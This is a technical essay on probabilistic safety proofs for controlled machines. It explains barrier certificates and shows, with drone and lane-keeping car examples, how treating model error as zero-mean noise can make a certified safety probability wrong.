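# Treating unmodeled dynamics and model residuals as random noise in closed-loop safety proofs

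## Residuals, noise and what a probabilistic safety proof assumes

Control engineers use mathematical proofs to show that a computer-controlled machine will stay out of dangerous states. These proofs rely on a model, a set of equations that predicts the machine's motion. No model matches its machine exactly, so many proofs add a random term to the equations to account for the mismatch. The result is then a probability, such as at least a 0.96 chance that the machine stays safe for the next hundred steps. This probability applies to the real machine only if the mismatch behaves like the random term, and often it does not. For example, a drone that is heavier than the weight used in its model will climb too slowly by about the same amount on every flight.

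### Plant, model and residual

The plant is the physical system under control. Its state x consists of the quantities that describe it at one moment. For a drone, these are position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. The plant's input u consists of the commands it receives. Time advances in steps, and x⁺ is the state one step after x. A model is a function f̂ that predicts the next state as f̂(x, u). A controller computes u from x. The plant and controller together form a closed loop, because each command affects the plant's next state and the controller uses that state to compute the next command.

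Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, a racing drone that won races against three human champions. The plant is a quadrotor, the model is a simulator of its motion, and the controller is a small neural network that they trained in the simulator by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. They report that a controller trained only in the simulator performs poorly on the real drone unless the simulator is first corrected with flight data.

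Once the controller is fixed, u is a function of x and drops out of the equations. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* for a loop in which the model and the controller are both neural networks. The two compose into one larger network f, and the closed loop is x⁺ = f(x) + v, where v is random.

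The residual is the observed next state minus the predicted one, e = x⁺ − f̂(x, u). To see what goes into it, write z for the plant's hidden states, those that the model leaves out, and f(x, z, u) for the plant's average next state at a given full state (x, z) and input u. Let z₀ be some reference value of the hidden states, such as still air. The residual then splits exactly:

e = [f(x, z₀, u) − f̂(x, u)] + [f(x, z, u) − f(x, z₀, u)] + v

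The last term, v, is the noise, the part of e that stays random even when the full state and the input are known. Its average is zero by construction because f already contains the average. The two brackets together are the model error, the part of e that the full state and the input determine. The first bracket depends only on quantities available to the controller. The second also depends on z and is the contribution of unmodeled dynamics, plant behaviour that the model omits. This contribution may look random to an observer who records only x and u, even though it follows from what the plant did a moment earlier.

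Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, split the next state in much the same way, into a nominal prediction, an "epistemic error" that depends on state and input, and noise. Their example is a drone whose mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Apart from a little drag, the input u changes the drone's speed by τu/m in one step of length τ. Suppose the model assumes 1 kg but the drone weighs 1.25 kg. From rest at full input, u = 5, the model predicts a gain in speed of 5τ, but the drone gains only 4τ. This shortfall of τ recurs on every trial, whereas gusts of wind push the drone in different directions from trial to trial.

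The forces on a fast quadrotor depend on how the air is already moving around its rotors, which no onboard sensor readily measures. *NeuroBEM* (Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a model fitted to 96 flights at speeds up to 65 km/h. A neural network predicts the leftover forces from current and past states, because a sequence of measurements carries information about the air that a single one lacks. The researchers also observed that tracking errors in aggressive manoeuvres repeat from flight to flight, and took this as a sign of unobserved state variables rather than chance. Data from the Swift drone support this view. Kaufmann and colleagues found its perception errors to be random and the errors of its dynamics model to be "largely deterministic". The two papers share authors, and both rely on fast flight inside motion-capture systems, so neither measures how much gusts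 would add outdoors. Still, they make it hard to regard the dynamics residual of this kind of vehicle as mostly noise.

An engineer can learn the predictable part of the residual and add it to the model. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) describes a quadrotor that does this in flight. A neural network adds a correction to the rigid-body equations, and training on recent transitions reduces the one-step prediction error. The remaining error is the residual of the improved model, and it has the same parts as the original residual.

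Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance that varies from trial to trial and that more data does not reduce, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of something fixed that more data or a better model can reduce. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that the border between them usually depends on the model. A die roll, for example, is chance only for someone who does not track the die's motion. Quantum events such as radioactive decay are the exception, since on the standard theory no richer model removes the randomness. Similarly to the die roll, a gust is noise in one model of a drone but a hidden state in another that includes the surrounding air. A safety proof requires knowing how much of the next residual could be predicted from the states so far, but not whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic.

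### The barrier theorem

A proof has to turn facts about a single step into a probability for a whole run. The usual instrument is a barrier certificate, or stochastic barrier function: a function B that assigns every state a number, low where runs start and high where they must not go. Let X₀ be the set of starting states, X_s the safe set and X_u the unsafe set, everything outside X_s. In the notation of Mazouz and colleagues, and with their optional scaling factor set to 1, B has to meet four conditions:

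1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. B(x) ≤ η for every x in X₀.
3. B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in X_u.
4. E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(x) + β for every x in X_s.

E[B(x⁺) | x] is the expected value of B after one step from x, and η and β are nonnegative numbers. If such a B exists, the plant stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − (η + βN). This lower bound is the certified probability.

Let x_k be the state after k steps and define W_k = B(x_k) + β(N − k). By condition 4, B rises by at most β on average in each step, while the second term falls by exactly β. The expected next value of W, given the past, is therefore at most its present value, which makes W a supermartingale. Condition 4 holds only inside the safe set, so we freeze the process if it leaves that set. W starts at no more than η + βN, so its expected final value is also at most η + βN. W ends at 1 or more on every unsafe run, by condition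 3, and at 0 or more on every other run, by condition 1. The expected final value is therefore at least the probability of an unsafe run, so that probability is at most η + βN.

The last step is a case of Ville's inequality, which bounds the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale ever exceeds a given level. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) give a full proof along these lines in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* and credit the underlying result to Kushner. Other papers write c for β and call the values of B along a run a c-martingale. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives the bound in that form, and according to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), most work on the safety of stochastic systems constructs certificates this way.

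Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, derive the same bound by working backwards one step at a time. With no steps left, the probability of being unsafe is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere. B lies above this function everywhere, and β limits what each backward step can add. Their example shows why B should not be made as close to this function as possible. The state makes a random walk with Gaussian steps of standard deviation 0.1, starts within 0.25 of zero and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. A fourth-degree polynomial certifies a safety probability of 0.8275. The 0-or-1 function certifies nothing, because about half of all steps from the edge of the safe set lead out of it. That makes β about 0.5, and the bound adds this worst case at every step.

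The first three conditions compare B with fixed numbers on fixed sets, so one can check them without knowing anything about the residual. Only condition 4 depends on the distribution of the noise, and only through an average. Strictly, the supermartingale argument needs this average given the whole past, not just the present state. Cosner and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d., meaning each draw follows the same distribution and carries no information about the others), and they note in a footnote that the two averages are then equal. If the residual has memory, the two may differ, and condition 4 has to hold for the average given the whole past.

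### How much condition 4 demands of the noise

Authors differ in how much they assume about the noise. From strongest to weakest, three versions matter:

1. The noise is i.i.d. and Gaussian with mean zero.
2. The noise terms are independent of one another, with mean zero and a variance of at most σ², whatever the shape of their law.
3. Given the present state and the past, the noise has mean zero and an expected square of at most σ².

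Each version implies the next. Mazouz and colleagues use the Gaussian version. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, allow independent noise with any known law, and Laurenti and Lahijanian allow any i.i.d. law. (A known nonzero mean is not a problem in these settings, since it can be moved into the model.) Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, drop independence and state every requirement as an average given the past.

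The weakest version of the assumption requires only that the residual's conditional mean, its average given the present state and the past, be zero. The residual may still grow with speed, alternate between calm and rough periods, or change its distribution halfway through a run in response to what has happened so far. Since the noise proper has mean zero by construction, the requirement applies to the model error, which must average zero given everything observed so far.

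For a quadratic barrier nothing more is necessary. Take a plant with one state variable, x⁺ = ax + e, and B(x) = x². Multiplying out the square gives

E[(ax + e)² | past] = a²x² + 2ax·E[e | past] + E[e² | past]

If the residual's conditional mean is zero, the cross term in the middle disappears and the last term is at most σ². For |a| ≤ 1, the expected growth of B is then at most σ², so β = σ² satisfies condition 4. The calculation does not assume that the residuals are Gaussian, independent or identically distributed. It does need their conditional mean to be zero, because otherwise the cross term remains.

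Quadratics are also the simplest polynomials that can serve as barriers. Mazouz and colleagues prove that no linear function can certify anything when the state can range over the whole space, because a sloping line falls below zero somewhere and violates condition 1. More elaborate barriers require more knowledge of the noise. With a fourth-degree polynomial, condition 4 also depends on the noise's third and fourth moments. With an exponential barrier, it depends on the average of an exponential of the noise, which can be infinite if the noise is heavy-tailed. For neural-network barriers, Mathiesen and colleagues divide the space of noise values into cells and bound the average cell by cell, which requires knowing the noise distribution.

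In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner and colleagues get a tighter bound by replacing Ville's inequality with a sharper one due to Freedman. They measure safety by a margin h that is positive inside the safe set. Besides the condition on the average of h, they require a limit on its conditional variance and a limit on how far it can drop below its expected value in one step. They note that the guarantee still holds if the noise distribution changes, as long as both limits are met. They tested this on the system x⁺ = 0.99x + d over as many as 400 steps, with three kinds of zero-mean noise: uniform between −1 and 1, a Gaussian truncated at those values, and a two-valued distribution that gives −1 with probability 1/6 and 0.2 otherwise. In 1,000 simulated runs of each, the share of failures stayed under the same bound.

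### A running example

A smaller version of that system will serve as a test case throughout. Let x be the distance in metres of a car from the middle of its lane. The model of the closed loop predicts 0.99x, which means that the controller removes one per cent of the deviation at each step, and the plant obeys

x⁺ = 0.99x + e

The safe set is |x| < 1, the run lasts 100 steps, and the car starts at x = 0. Suppose an engineer has measured residuals with a standard deviation of 0.02, or two centimetres, and models e as zero-mean noise with that standard deviation.

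The function B(x) = x² satisfies the first three conditions because it is never negative, equals 0 at the start (so η = 0), and is at least 1 wherever |x| ≥ 1. For condition 4, the expected value of B after one step is 0.9801x² + 0.0004. This exceeds x² by at most 0.0004, at x = 0, so β = 0.0004. The certified probability is 1 − (0 + 0.0004 × 100) = 0.96.

If the noise were i.i.d. and Gaussian, 0.96 would greatly understate the probability of staying in the safe set. After 100 steps the standard deviation of x is about 0.13, the edge of the safe set is more than seven standard deviations away, and the chance of leaving during the run is below one in a billion. But i.i.d. noise that equals +1 or −1 with probability 0.0002 each, and zero otherwise, also has mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. With this noise, the car stays at the centre of its lane until the first jump takes it out of the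 safe set, so it stays safe for 100 steps with probability 0.9996¹⁰⁰, or about 0.9608. Cosner and colleagues' 2023 paper proves a sharper form of the theorem that accounts for the pull towards zero, and it certifies exactly 0.9996¹⁰⁰ for this example. No proof that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the noise can guarantee a higher probability. Assuming Gaussian noise, where one can justify it, gives a much higher guarantee, but the 0.96 holds without that assumption.

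The length of the run matters more. The simple bound falls by 0.0004 with every step and reaches zero at 2,500 steps, where the sharper form still gives about 0.37. Some decline is unavoidable with unbounded noise, because a draw large enough to push the state out of the safe set will eventually occur. Cosner and colleagues therefore insist on a finite horizon.

The engineer's measurements don't establish that the residual's conditional mean is zero, which the proof requires. The standard deviation of the recorded residuals supports the figure of 0.0004, and their average may well be zero, but a zero average doesn't imply a zero conditional mean. Suppose the true residual always pushes the car two centimetres away from the middle of the lane, to the right when the car is right of centre and to the left when it is left of centre. Over a record that covers both sides equally, this residual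 has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, as the example requires, yet anyone who knows which side the car is on can predict it perfectly.

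## How and why model error is entered as noise

In the lane example, an engineer measured the residuals, computed their standard deviation, and entered the residuals in the equations as zero-mean noise with that standard deviation. Noise terms for learned models often arise this way. Each step looks reasonable, but the last one assumes that nobody can predict the residuals.

### The usual procedure

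1. Run the plant, or a simulator of it, and record transitions (state, input and next state).
2. Fit a model f̂ to the transitions, usually by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors.
3. Compute the residuals.
4. Estimate the covariance of the residuals, the matrix that extends the variance to several state variables.
5. Write the closed loop as x⁺ = f̂(x, u) + v, where v is random with mean zero and this covariance.
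6. Find a barrier certificate for this equation and report the certified probability.

The covariance describes how large the residuals were, on average, over one record. The assumption in step 5 is that the same covariance applies at every future time step, from every state.

*Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) follows steps 2 to 4 almost exactly, but it models the error of a robot's state estimator instead of the robot's motion. It fits a model of how this error develops between corrections, subtracts the model's predictions, and fits a covariance to the squares and products of the residuals. In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026), a neural network that predicts the noise covariance is trained for a good match over a whole predicted trajectory. Errors that build up over many steps, whether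 systematic or random, therefore increase the predicted noise.

A definition in *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (2026) makes it easy to see what ends up in the covariance. There, the residuals of a candidate model are the noise that the model needs in order to reproduce the data. The paper works with models that are linear in their coefficients. Let each column of Φ hold the quantities that the model multiplies by its coefficients, such as a recorded state and input. Let Y hold the states that followed and W the noise that actually occurred, so that Y = θ*Φ + W for the true coefficients θ*. A candidate θ then needs the noise

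Y − θΦ = W + (θ* − θ)Φ

The last term is model error, and it depends on the state and input.

In the lane example, suppose the true closed loop multiplies x by 1.01 instead of the model's 0.99. The residual then contains an extra 0.02x. If the recorded deviations have a standard deviation of 14 centimetres, this raises the variance of the residuals by only two per cent. A hundred such transitions would be too few to reveal the mistake, because they determine the factor only to within about 0.014. But with a factor above 1, the car drifts away from the middle of its lane, while the model predicts that it returns.

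Checking the residuals for correlation with the state does not help show that they are random noise. For any plant, least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with the rows of the regressor matrix Φ on the data used for fitting, so the check always passes.

### A theorem about the model

The work of Mazouz and colleagues on neural-network models illustrates the result of step 6. Their algorithm takes a constant covariance for the Gaussian noise as an input, and their theorem bounds the probability that the state of the network-plus-noise model leaves the safe set. The theorem doesn't cover the plant itself, which is only the source of the training data. In their case studies, that data came from simulators of three standard OpenAI Gym test problems and a wheeled robot called Husky.

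One of the test problems is a pendulum whose published equations contain no random term. With a fixed controller, the pendulum's next state is a function of its present angle and velocity. The residual of a network trained on this pendulum is therefore entirely model error, apart from rounding error, and has the same value every time the pendulum returns to the same state.

Their results also show that the certified probability can vary widely while the plant stays the same. They trained several networks on the pendulum under one controller and divided the state space into 480 regions to bound each network's output. The certified probability was 0.995 for the network with one hidden layer, 0.919 with two layers, 0.788 with three and 0.124 with five. (The tabulated values of β fit a one-step horizon.) Much of this drop comes from the difficulty of bounding deep networks, since a finer division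 into 1,920 regions raised the five-layer figure to 0.492. Each figure can be a correct lower bound for its own network's equations. Applying one to the pendulum would require showing that the barrier's expected growth stays within β when the pendulum's true next state replaces the network's prediction.

### Lumping everything into process noise

In *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments*, Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021) are unusually open about treating model error as noise. They study a plant with known equations and added process noise w, which is i.i.d. with unknown mean and covariance. They say w may represent an unknown environment around a well-modelled robot. When the robot itself is not fully known, they say one can instead "lump all model uncertainties" into w, such as unmodelled dynamics and parameter errors.

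Their controller learns the covariance while the plant runs. After t steps it has an estimate Σ̂, the average of the products of past prediction errors. Let n be the number of state variables. For the next command, the controller considers every w that satisfies

wᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ w ≤ tn / ((t − n − 1)δ)

and picks a command that keeps the next state safe for all of them. If such a command exists, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. In the lane example, with t = 100, δ = 0.05 and an estimated standard deviation of two centimetres, the car has to aim at least nine centimetres inside the edge. A second version of the theorem, based on Chebyshev's inequality, reduces this to about five and a half centimetres.

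The proof calculates the expected value of wᵀΣ̂⁻¹w by splitting it into a factor for w and a factor for Σ̂⁻¹. The split is valid if the next w is independent of the earlier values used to estimate Σ̂, as it is for i.i.d. noise. This independence fails once w contains an error that depends on the state, because the earlier values of w helped bring the plant to its present state, which determines part of the next w. For example, if a robot spends a hundred steps on dry concrete with residuals of a millimetre and then rolls onto ice, its Σ̂ has been estimated only from the residuals on concrete.

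Farokhi and colleagues recognize this difficulty. Later in their paper, they divide the state space into regions and estimate a separate mean and covariance for each, assuming that these do not change abruptly between neighbouring regions. This is an improvement, but the controller then needs data from a region before it can estimate the model error there well.

In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) count unmodelled dynamics among the sources of uncertainty. They avoid assuming known bounds on the disturbance because such assumptions "are uncommon in practice and lead to overly conservative performance". Instead, they model the disturbance as random, allow it to be unbounded, and assume "for simplicity" that its distribution does not depend on state or time.

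Researchers tested a controller on a four-legged robot, a Unitree GO2, walking a course three metres long and one metre wide. The course included a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered in slippery plates. The robot's model adds up its commanded velocities and does not include the slope. The researchers recorded 5,000 steps on the same course to characterise the disturbance. A controller that assumed zero disturbance consistently let the robot slide out of the safe set, while one that used the recorded disturbances succeeded in four runs out of five.

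A large part of this disturbance must have been model error, since the ramp always pushes the robot towards the same side. The method could handle this because it uses the recorded disturbances without forcing their mean to zero. But the disturbances were recorded on the same course used for the test, so the experiment is little evidence of how the method would perform on a different slope. Five runs are also too few to check a probability. Four of the five succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.99 for the success rate.

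Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, assumes i.i.d. noise and calls this "standard in stochastic control settings". His method for estimating the size of the noise is better than steps 1 to 4. The engineer runs the plant many times from the same state with the same inputs, so the runs differ only because of noise. A fixed model error repeats in every run and adds nothing to the spread after the first step. This works only if the hidden states also start from the same values each time. A drone that takes off into air still turbulent from its last flight would violate that condition.

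Lavaei's method allows the plant's coefficients to be unknown, but it assumes that a given list of functions can express the plant's motion. If the list lacks a term, the resulting model error repeats from run to run, so the spread between runs won't include it.

### The case against worst-case bounds

The main alternative to treating model error as noise is to bound it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) presents the two ways to include model error in an analysis as a disturbance of limited size or a probabilistic description. It also warns that probabilistic methods can be overconfident. Bayesian linear regression, which computes a distribution over a model's coefficients, gives too narrow a range if the model lacks the right terms.

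A proof that uses a bound has to hold for every disturbance within it, so the bound must be known. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) assumes known limits on the disturbance and on its rate of change, and suggests computing them from simulation or test data. But the system may later meet a larger disturbance than any in the data, such as a stronger gust. Lavaei makes this point in favour of noise with unbounded support, which he considers "a more realistic representation of real-world noise characteristics". A Gaussian term at least assigns some probability to a very large error, whereas a proof with a bound guarantees nothing once the disturbance exceeds it.

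The other complaint is conservatism. In the lane example, if the engineer bounds the residual at six centimetres, or three standard deviations, the worst case is that all one hundred pushes have full strength and the same direction, and the car ends up 3.8 metres from the middle. To certify the car, the engineer would need a bound below 1.6 centimetres, which is less than one standard deviation. Yet the previous section showed that with i.i.d. Gaussian residuals, the car would almost never leave its lane.

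Lavaei makes a similar comparison for his own method, which uses the square of the disturbance. For a disturbance between −0.2 and 0.2, the worst-case square is 0.04, while the average square under a uniform distribution is 0.0133. He then tested both approaches on a simulated spacecraft with disturbances of up to 0.15 on each axis. The worst-case method found no controller, but the stochastic method found one and certified a safety probability of 0.93 over 20 steps, with 96 per cent confidence that the data were not misleading.

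This is a fair argument if the disturbance is random, as it was in the simulation. The reduction to a third comes entirely from assuming that the disturbance is spread evenly over its range. A disturbance that stays at 0.2 has an average square of 0.04, the same as the worst case. A misaligned wheel likewise pushes the car towards the same side at every step, and the worst-case calculation is then not pessimistic. Lavaei concedes that a robust controller is preferable where one exists, since it adds no risk.

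An engineer can also treat different parts of the residual differently. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) adds random noise to the true dynamics "to capture environment uncertainty" and keeps the gap between prediction and execution as a separate quantity. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) trains several networks, each with its own noise estimate, and takes their disagreement as a sign of missing data. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) bounds the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator by a function of state and input. So the case against crude worst-case bounds is strong, but it does not by itself justify treating model error as noise. That requires showing that the error behaves like noise, which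 it does in a few situations.

### Rounding errors

Digital sensors and actuators round numbers to a set of evenly spaced values. If these values are q apart, rounding a number x to the nearest one produces an error between −q/2 and q/2. This error is a fixed function of x, but engineers have long modelled it as uniform random noise with variance q²/12. William Bennett of Bell Labs gave the classic justification in 1948. If the signal varies smoothly over many rounding steps and stays within the device's range, the errors are nearly uniform and nearly uncorrelated from one sample to the next.

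Bernard Widrow later expressed this using the characteristic function of the signal x, φ(s) = E[exp(isx)]. The rounding error depends only on where x lies between two neighbouring values, and the Fourier coefficients of that position's distribution are φ(2πk/q) for integers k. The error is therefore exactly uniform if and only if φ(2πk/q) = 0 for every nonzero integer k. If φ vanishes beyond some frequency below 2π/q, which was Widrow's condition, the error is also uncorrelated with the signal. Errors at different times are independent if the corresponding condition holds for the joint characteristic function. A Gaussian signal never meets these conditions exactly, but it comes very close when its standard deviation equals q, where φ(2π/q) is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. When the standard deviation is q/4, φ(2π/q) is 0.29 and the noise model is poor.

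Even a perfectly uniform error does not satisfy condition 4 of the barrier theorem, because anyone who knows x also knows its rounding error.

Dither, a small random signal added before rounding, solves this problem. The dither is uniform with width q and drawn afresh at every step. If x lies a fraction r of the way from one rounded value to the next, the device rounds up with probability r and down with probability 1 − r. The average result is exactly x, and the expected squared error is r(1 − r)q², at most q²/4. Both results hold given x and the whole past, so the error meets the weakest of the three noise assumptions in the previous section. If the device also subtracts the dither after rounding, the error is uniform and independent of x, with variance q²/12.

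Without dither, feedback can produce behaviour that the noise model excludes. Suppose the car's steering can shift it sideways only by whole multiples of two centimetres per step, and the controller commands a correction of 0.01x. Inside the lane this is always less than one centimetre, so the steering rounds it to zero and the car receives no correction. The rounding error has size 0.01x and cancels the correction. Bennett's condition fails here because the commanded correction never spans even one rounding step.

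A controller that overcorrects does worse. Let the model of the closed loop be x⁺ = −0.99x, with the same steering. A car 98 centimetres to the right needs a shift of 195.02 centimetres to the left, which the steering rounds to 196. The car lands 98 centimetres to the left, and the next correction takes it back to where it started. Engineers call this repeating pattern a limit cycle. Under the noise model, the car's position would settle to a standard deviation of about four centimetres.

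### Fast hidden dynamics

Hidden states can even produce residuals that match i.i.d. noise exactly. Let z be a hidden number between 0 and 1. At every step the plant doubles z and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. The residual is +2 centimetres if z is at least one half and −2 centimetres otherwise. Each step shifts the binary digits of z one place to the left, and the first digit after the point determines the sign of the residual. If z starts from a uniformly random value, its binary digits are independent fair coin flips. The residuals are therefore i.i.d. with mean zero and a standard deviation of two centimetres, and the certified 0.96 is valid for this car. That probability is over the random starting value of z, since everything after the start is deterministic.

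Physical hidden dynamics rarely fit the noise model well, but they can come close under three conditions. Their average effect on x must be zero at every state and input, because otherwise the average belongs in the model. Their past must stop affecting them within one sampling interval. The plant's motion must not affect them either, because the controller would then in effect influence its own noise. Mathematicians call a system mixing if it loses its dependence on its starting point in the way the second condition requires. For fast, chaotic hidden systems with this property, there are theorems showing that the slow variable approaches a process driven by true random noise.

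Successive residuals are nearly independent only if the influence of the hidden state decays quickly relative to the sampling interval. If that influence decays exponentially with time constant T and the engineer samples at intervals Δ, successive residuals have a correlation of exp(−Δ/T). When Δ is five times T, the correlation is 0.007, which raises the long-run variance of x in the lane example by about one per cent. When Δ is a tenth of T, the correlation is 0.9. The residuals still have a standard deviation of two centimetres, but they push x in the same direction for many steps in a row, so its long-run standard deviation grows from 14 to about 60 centimetres.

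A faster controller therefore makes the noise model worse, because it samples the same hidden dynamics more often. For the quadrotors in the previous section, the effects of past airflow around the rotors last longer than the sampling interval, so the airflow does not count as fast.

### Nonlinear distortion

Engineers often fit a linear model to a nonlinear plant by feeding the plant a random input signal. Johan Schoukens and Rik Pintelon developed the theory of such fits. They call the result the best linear approximation, meaning the linear model with the smallest mean squared error for that class of input. For Gaussian inputs and a wide class of nonlinear plants, the part of the output that this model misses has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the input. In a frequency analysis, it looks much like ordinary measurement noise.

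A residual can be uncorrelated with the input and still be completely determined by it. Suppose the output is u³, where the input u is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The best linear approximation is 3u, which leaves the residual u³ − 3u. Its correlation with u is E[u⁴] − 3E[u²] = 3 − 3 = 0, but the residual is always 2 when u = 2 and always 18 when u = 3. Its conditional mean given u is therefore its actual value, so it cannot serve as noise in a proof that relies on a conditional mean of zero.

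An engineer can distinguish real noise from the distortion by applying the same random signal several times, because only the noise changes between repetitions. A new random signal changes both. Schoukens and Pintelon use this to measure the two separately, and their idea is similar to Lavaei's repeated runs.

Feedback adds another complication, because the approximation depends on the size of the input. For an input with standard deviation s, the best linear gain of the cube is 3s², so an engineer who identifies the plant at s = 1 finds a gain of 3. If the finished controller keeps the input at s = 0.5, the best gain is 0.75. The old model's residuals are then clearly correlated with the input, so the noise description that was accurate in the experiment no longer holds.

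### Inflated process noise in Kalman filters

Engineers have long and successfully treated model error as noise in state estimation. A Kalman filter estimates a plant's state by combining a model's prediction with a new measurement at every step, weighting the two according to the process noise variance Q and the measurement noise variance R. Ala, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Physics constrained learning of stochastic characteristics*, note that Q and R are usually not well known, that choosing them takes an experienced designer, and that a bad choice can make the filter diverge. Designers who distrust their model commonly set Q higher than the actual noise warrants. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) automates the choice, using a neural network to adjust both covariances over time when the physical model is incomplete.

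A larger Q helps even when the model error is deterministic, because it makes the filter rely less on the wrong model. Suppose the filter models the car as stationary, but the car drifts by a distance b at every step. With Q = 0.011R, the filter corrects a tenth of the gap between prediction and measurement at each step, and its estimate ends up trailing the car by 9b. With Q = 0.5R, it corrects half the gap and trails by only b. However, the larger Q lets more measurement noise into the estimate, raising its random variance from about 0.05R to 0.33R.

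Treating model error as noise works in a filter because the new measurement at each step moves the estimate back towards the true state. A safety proof's conclusion is fixed before the run starts, and no measurement will correct it. Even if the filter tracks the car closely, the car may still drift out of the lane.

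## Residuals that are biased or follow the state

A car that drifts steadily out of its lane violates condition 4 of the barrier theorem, even if its residuals have exactly the standard deviation the engineer entered. The violation comes from a single term in the calculation.

### The deleted cross term

Let m(x) be the residual's conditional mean when the state is x, and let s²(x) be the average of its square there. The first section's expansion for the barrier B(x) = x² then reads

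E[(ax + e)² | x] = a²x² + 2a·x·m(x) + s²(x)

An engineer who enters the residual as zero-mean noise deletes the middle term and replaces s²(x) with a single number σ².

The middle term is positive where the average residual pushes the car away from the middle of the lane, and negative where it pushes the car back. The controller's correction reduces x² by 0.0199x² at every step, which leaves room for some outward push. If s²(x) is 0.0004, condition 4 still holds with β = 0.0004 as long as 1.98·x·m(x) is at most 0.0199x². The average outward push can therefore be up to about one per cent of the deviation, which is one centimetre at the edge of the lane but only one millimetre when the car is ten centimetres from the middle.

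The deleted cross term is easy to underestimate because σ² contains the square of the residual, while the cross term contains the residual itself. At the edge of the lane, an outward push of two centimetres adds 0.0004 through its square and 0.0396 through the cross term, which is 99 times as much. A better model shrinks both numbers but increases their ratio. A push of two millimetres adds 0.000004 and 0.00396 respectively, a ratio of 990.

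Replacing s²(x) with a constant can also understate the residual's variance. Suppose the residual is wx, where w is drawn independently at each step with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. Its conditional mean is zero everywhere, and in data recorded about ten centimetres from the middle, its standard deviation is the assumed two centimetres. At the edge, however, its standard deviation is 20 centimetres, and x² grows by an expected 0.0201 per step, fifty times β. The residual's expected square there exceeds σ², which violates the weakest noise assumption of the first section.

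### A constant residual

If the residual is +0.02 at every step, as it might be for a car with a slightly misaligned wheel, its mean square is 0.0004, the same as that of the assumed noise. Near the edge of the lane, the deleted term adds 0.0396 to x², the squared residual adds 0.0004, and the controller's correction subtracts 0.0199. So x² grows by about 0.0201 per step, while the certificate allows growth of only 0.0004.

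Starting from the middle, the car's position after k steps is

x_k = 2(1 − 0.99^k)

which approaches two metres. The car is 99 centimetres from the middle after 68 steps and crosses the edge at step 69. This happens on every run, so the true probability of staying safe for 100 steps is zero, although the certified probability is 0.96.

The car can leave its lane even when bias is only part of the residual. A bias of 1.6 centimetres plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 centimetres also has a mean square of 0.0004 square metres. If the noise is Gaussian, the car is outside its lane at step 100 with probability 0.57. If the bias is instead 1.2 centimetres and the standard deviation is 1.6 centimetres, the average position at step 100 is 76 centimetres and the car usually stays in its lane. When the noise is Gaussian, the certificate has enough slack to tolerate this smaller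 bias, but the engineer cannot tell from the proof how large a bias it can tolerate.

Biases are more dangerous than noise of the same size because they accumulate faster. Without the controller's correction, x⁺ = x + e. After N steps, a bias b moves the car by Nb, while independent noise with standard deviation σ spreads its position by only √N·σ, because many of the pushes cancel. With b = σ = 0.02, that is 2 metres for the bias and 20 centimetres for the noise after 100 steps, and 200 metres and 2 metres after 10,000. The term βN in the certificate describes the growth due to noise, for which the expected square of the position is Nσ², whereas for a bias the square is N²b².

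The controller's correction limits both effects. The bias can move the car at most b/(1 − a), or 2 metres, and the noise produces a long-run standard deviation of σ/√(1 − a²), or 14 centimetres.

Small biases are hard to detect because the average of n independent residuals has a standard error of σ/√n. Without the controller's correction, a bias larger than σ/√N outweighs the noise over N steps. To detect such a bias, the engineer therefore needs a record at least as long as the run, and preferably several times longer.

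Integral action is a standard remedy for constant biases. The controller keeps a running sum of past deviations and subtracts a small multiple of it from the command. If the multiple is 0.0025, the biased car strays at most 36 centimetres from the middle and then returns. Constant biases are therefore less of a concern in practice. But integral action adds the running sum to the state, so the certificate for x⁺ = 0.99x + e no longer applies to the loop.

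### Opposite biases in pooled data

A known nonzero mean in the residuals is harmless because the engineer can move it into the model. The engineer finds the mean by averaging the residuals in a record, then subtracts it. This works if the bias is the same throughout the record and in every future run.

Suppose instead that the record pools ten runs. In five of them a steady crosswind pushes the car two centimetres to the right per step, and in the other five it pushes the car two centimetres to the left. The average over the whole record is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the standard deviation is two centimetres. The engineer gets the same noise model and the same certified 0.96 as before. But in every new run with either wind, the car leaves its lane at step 69.

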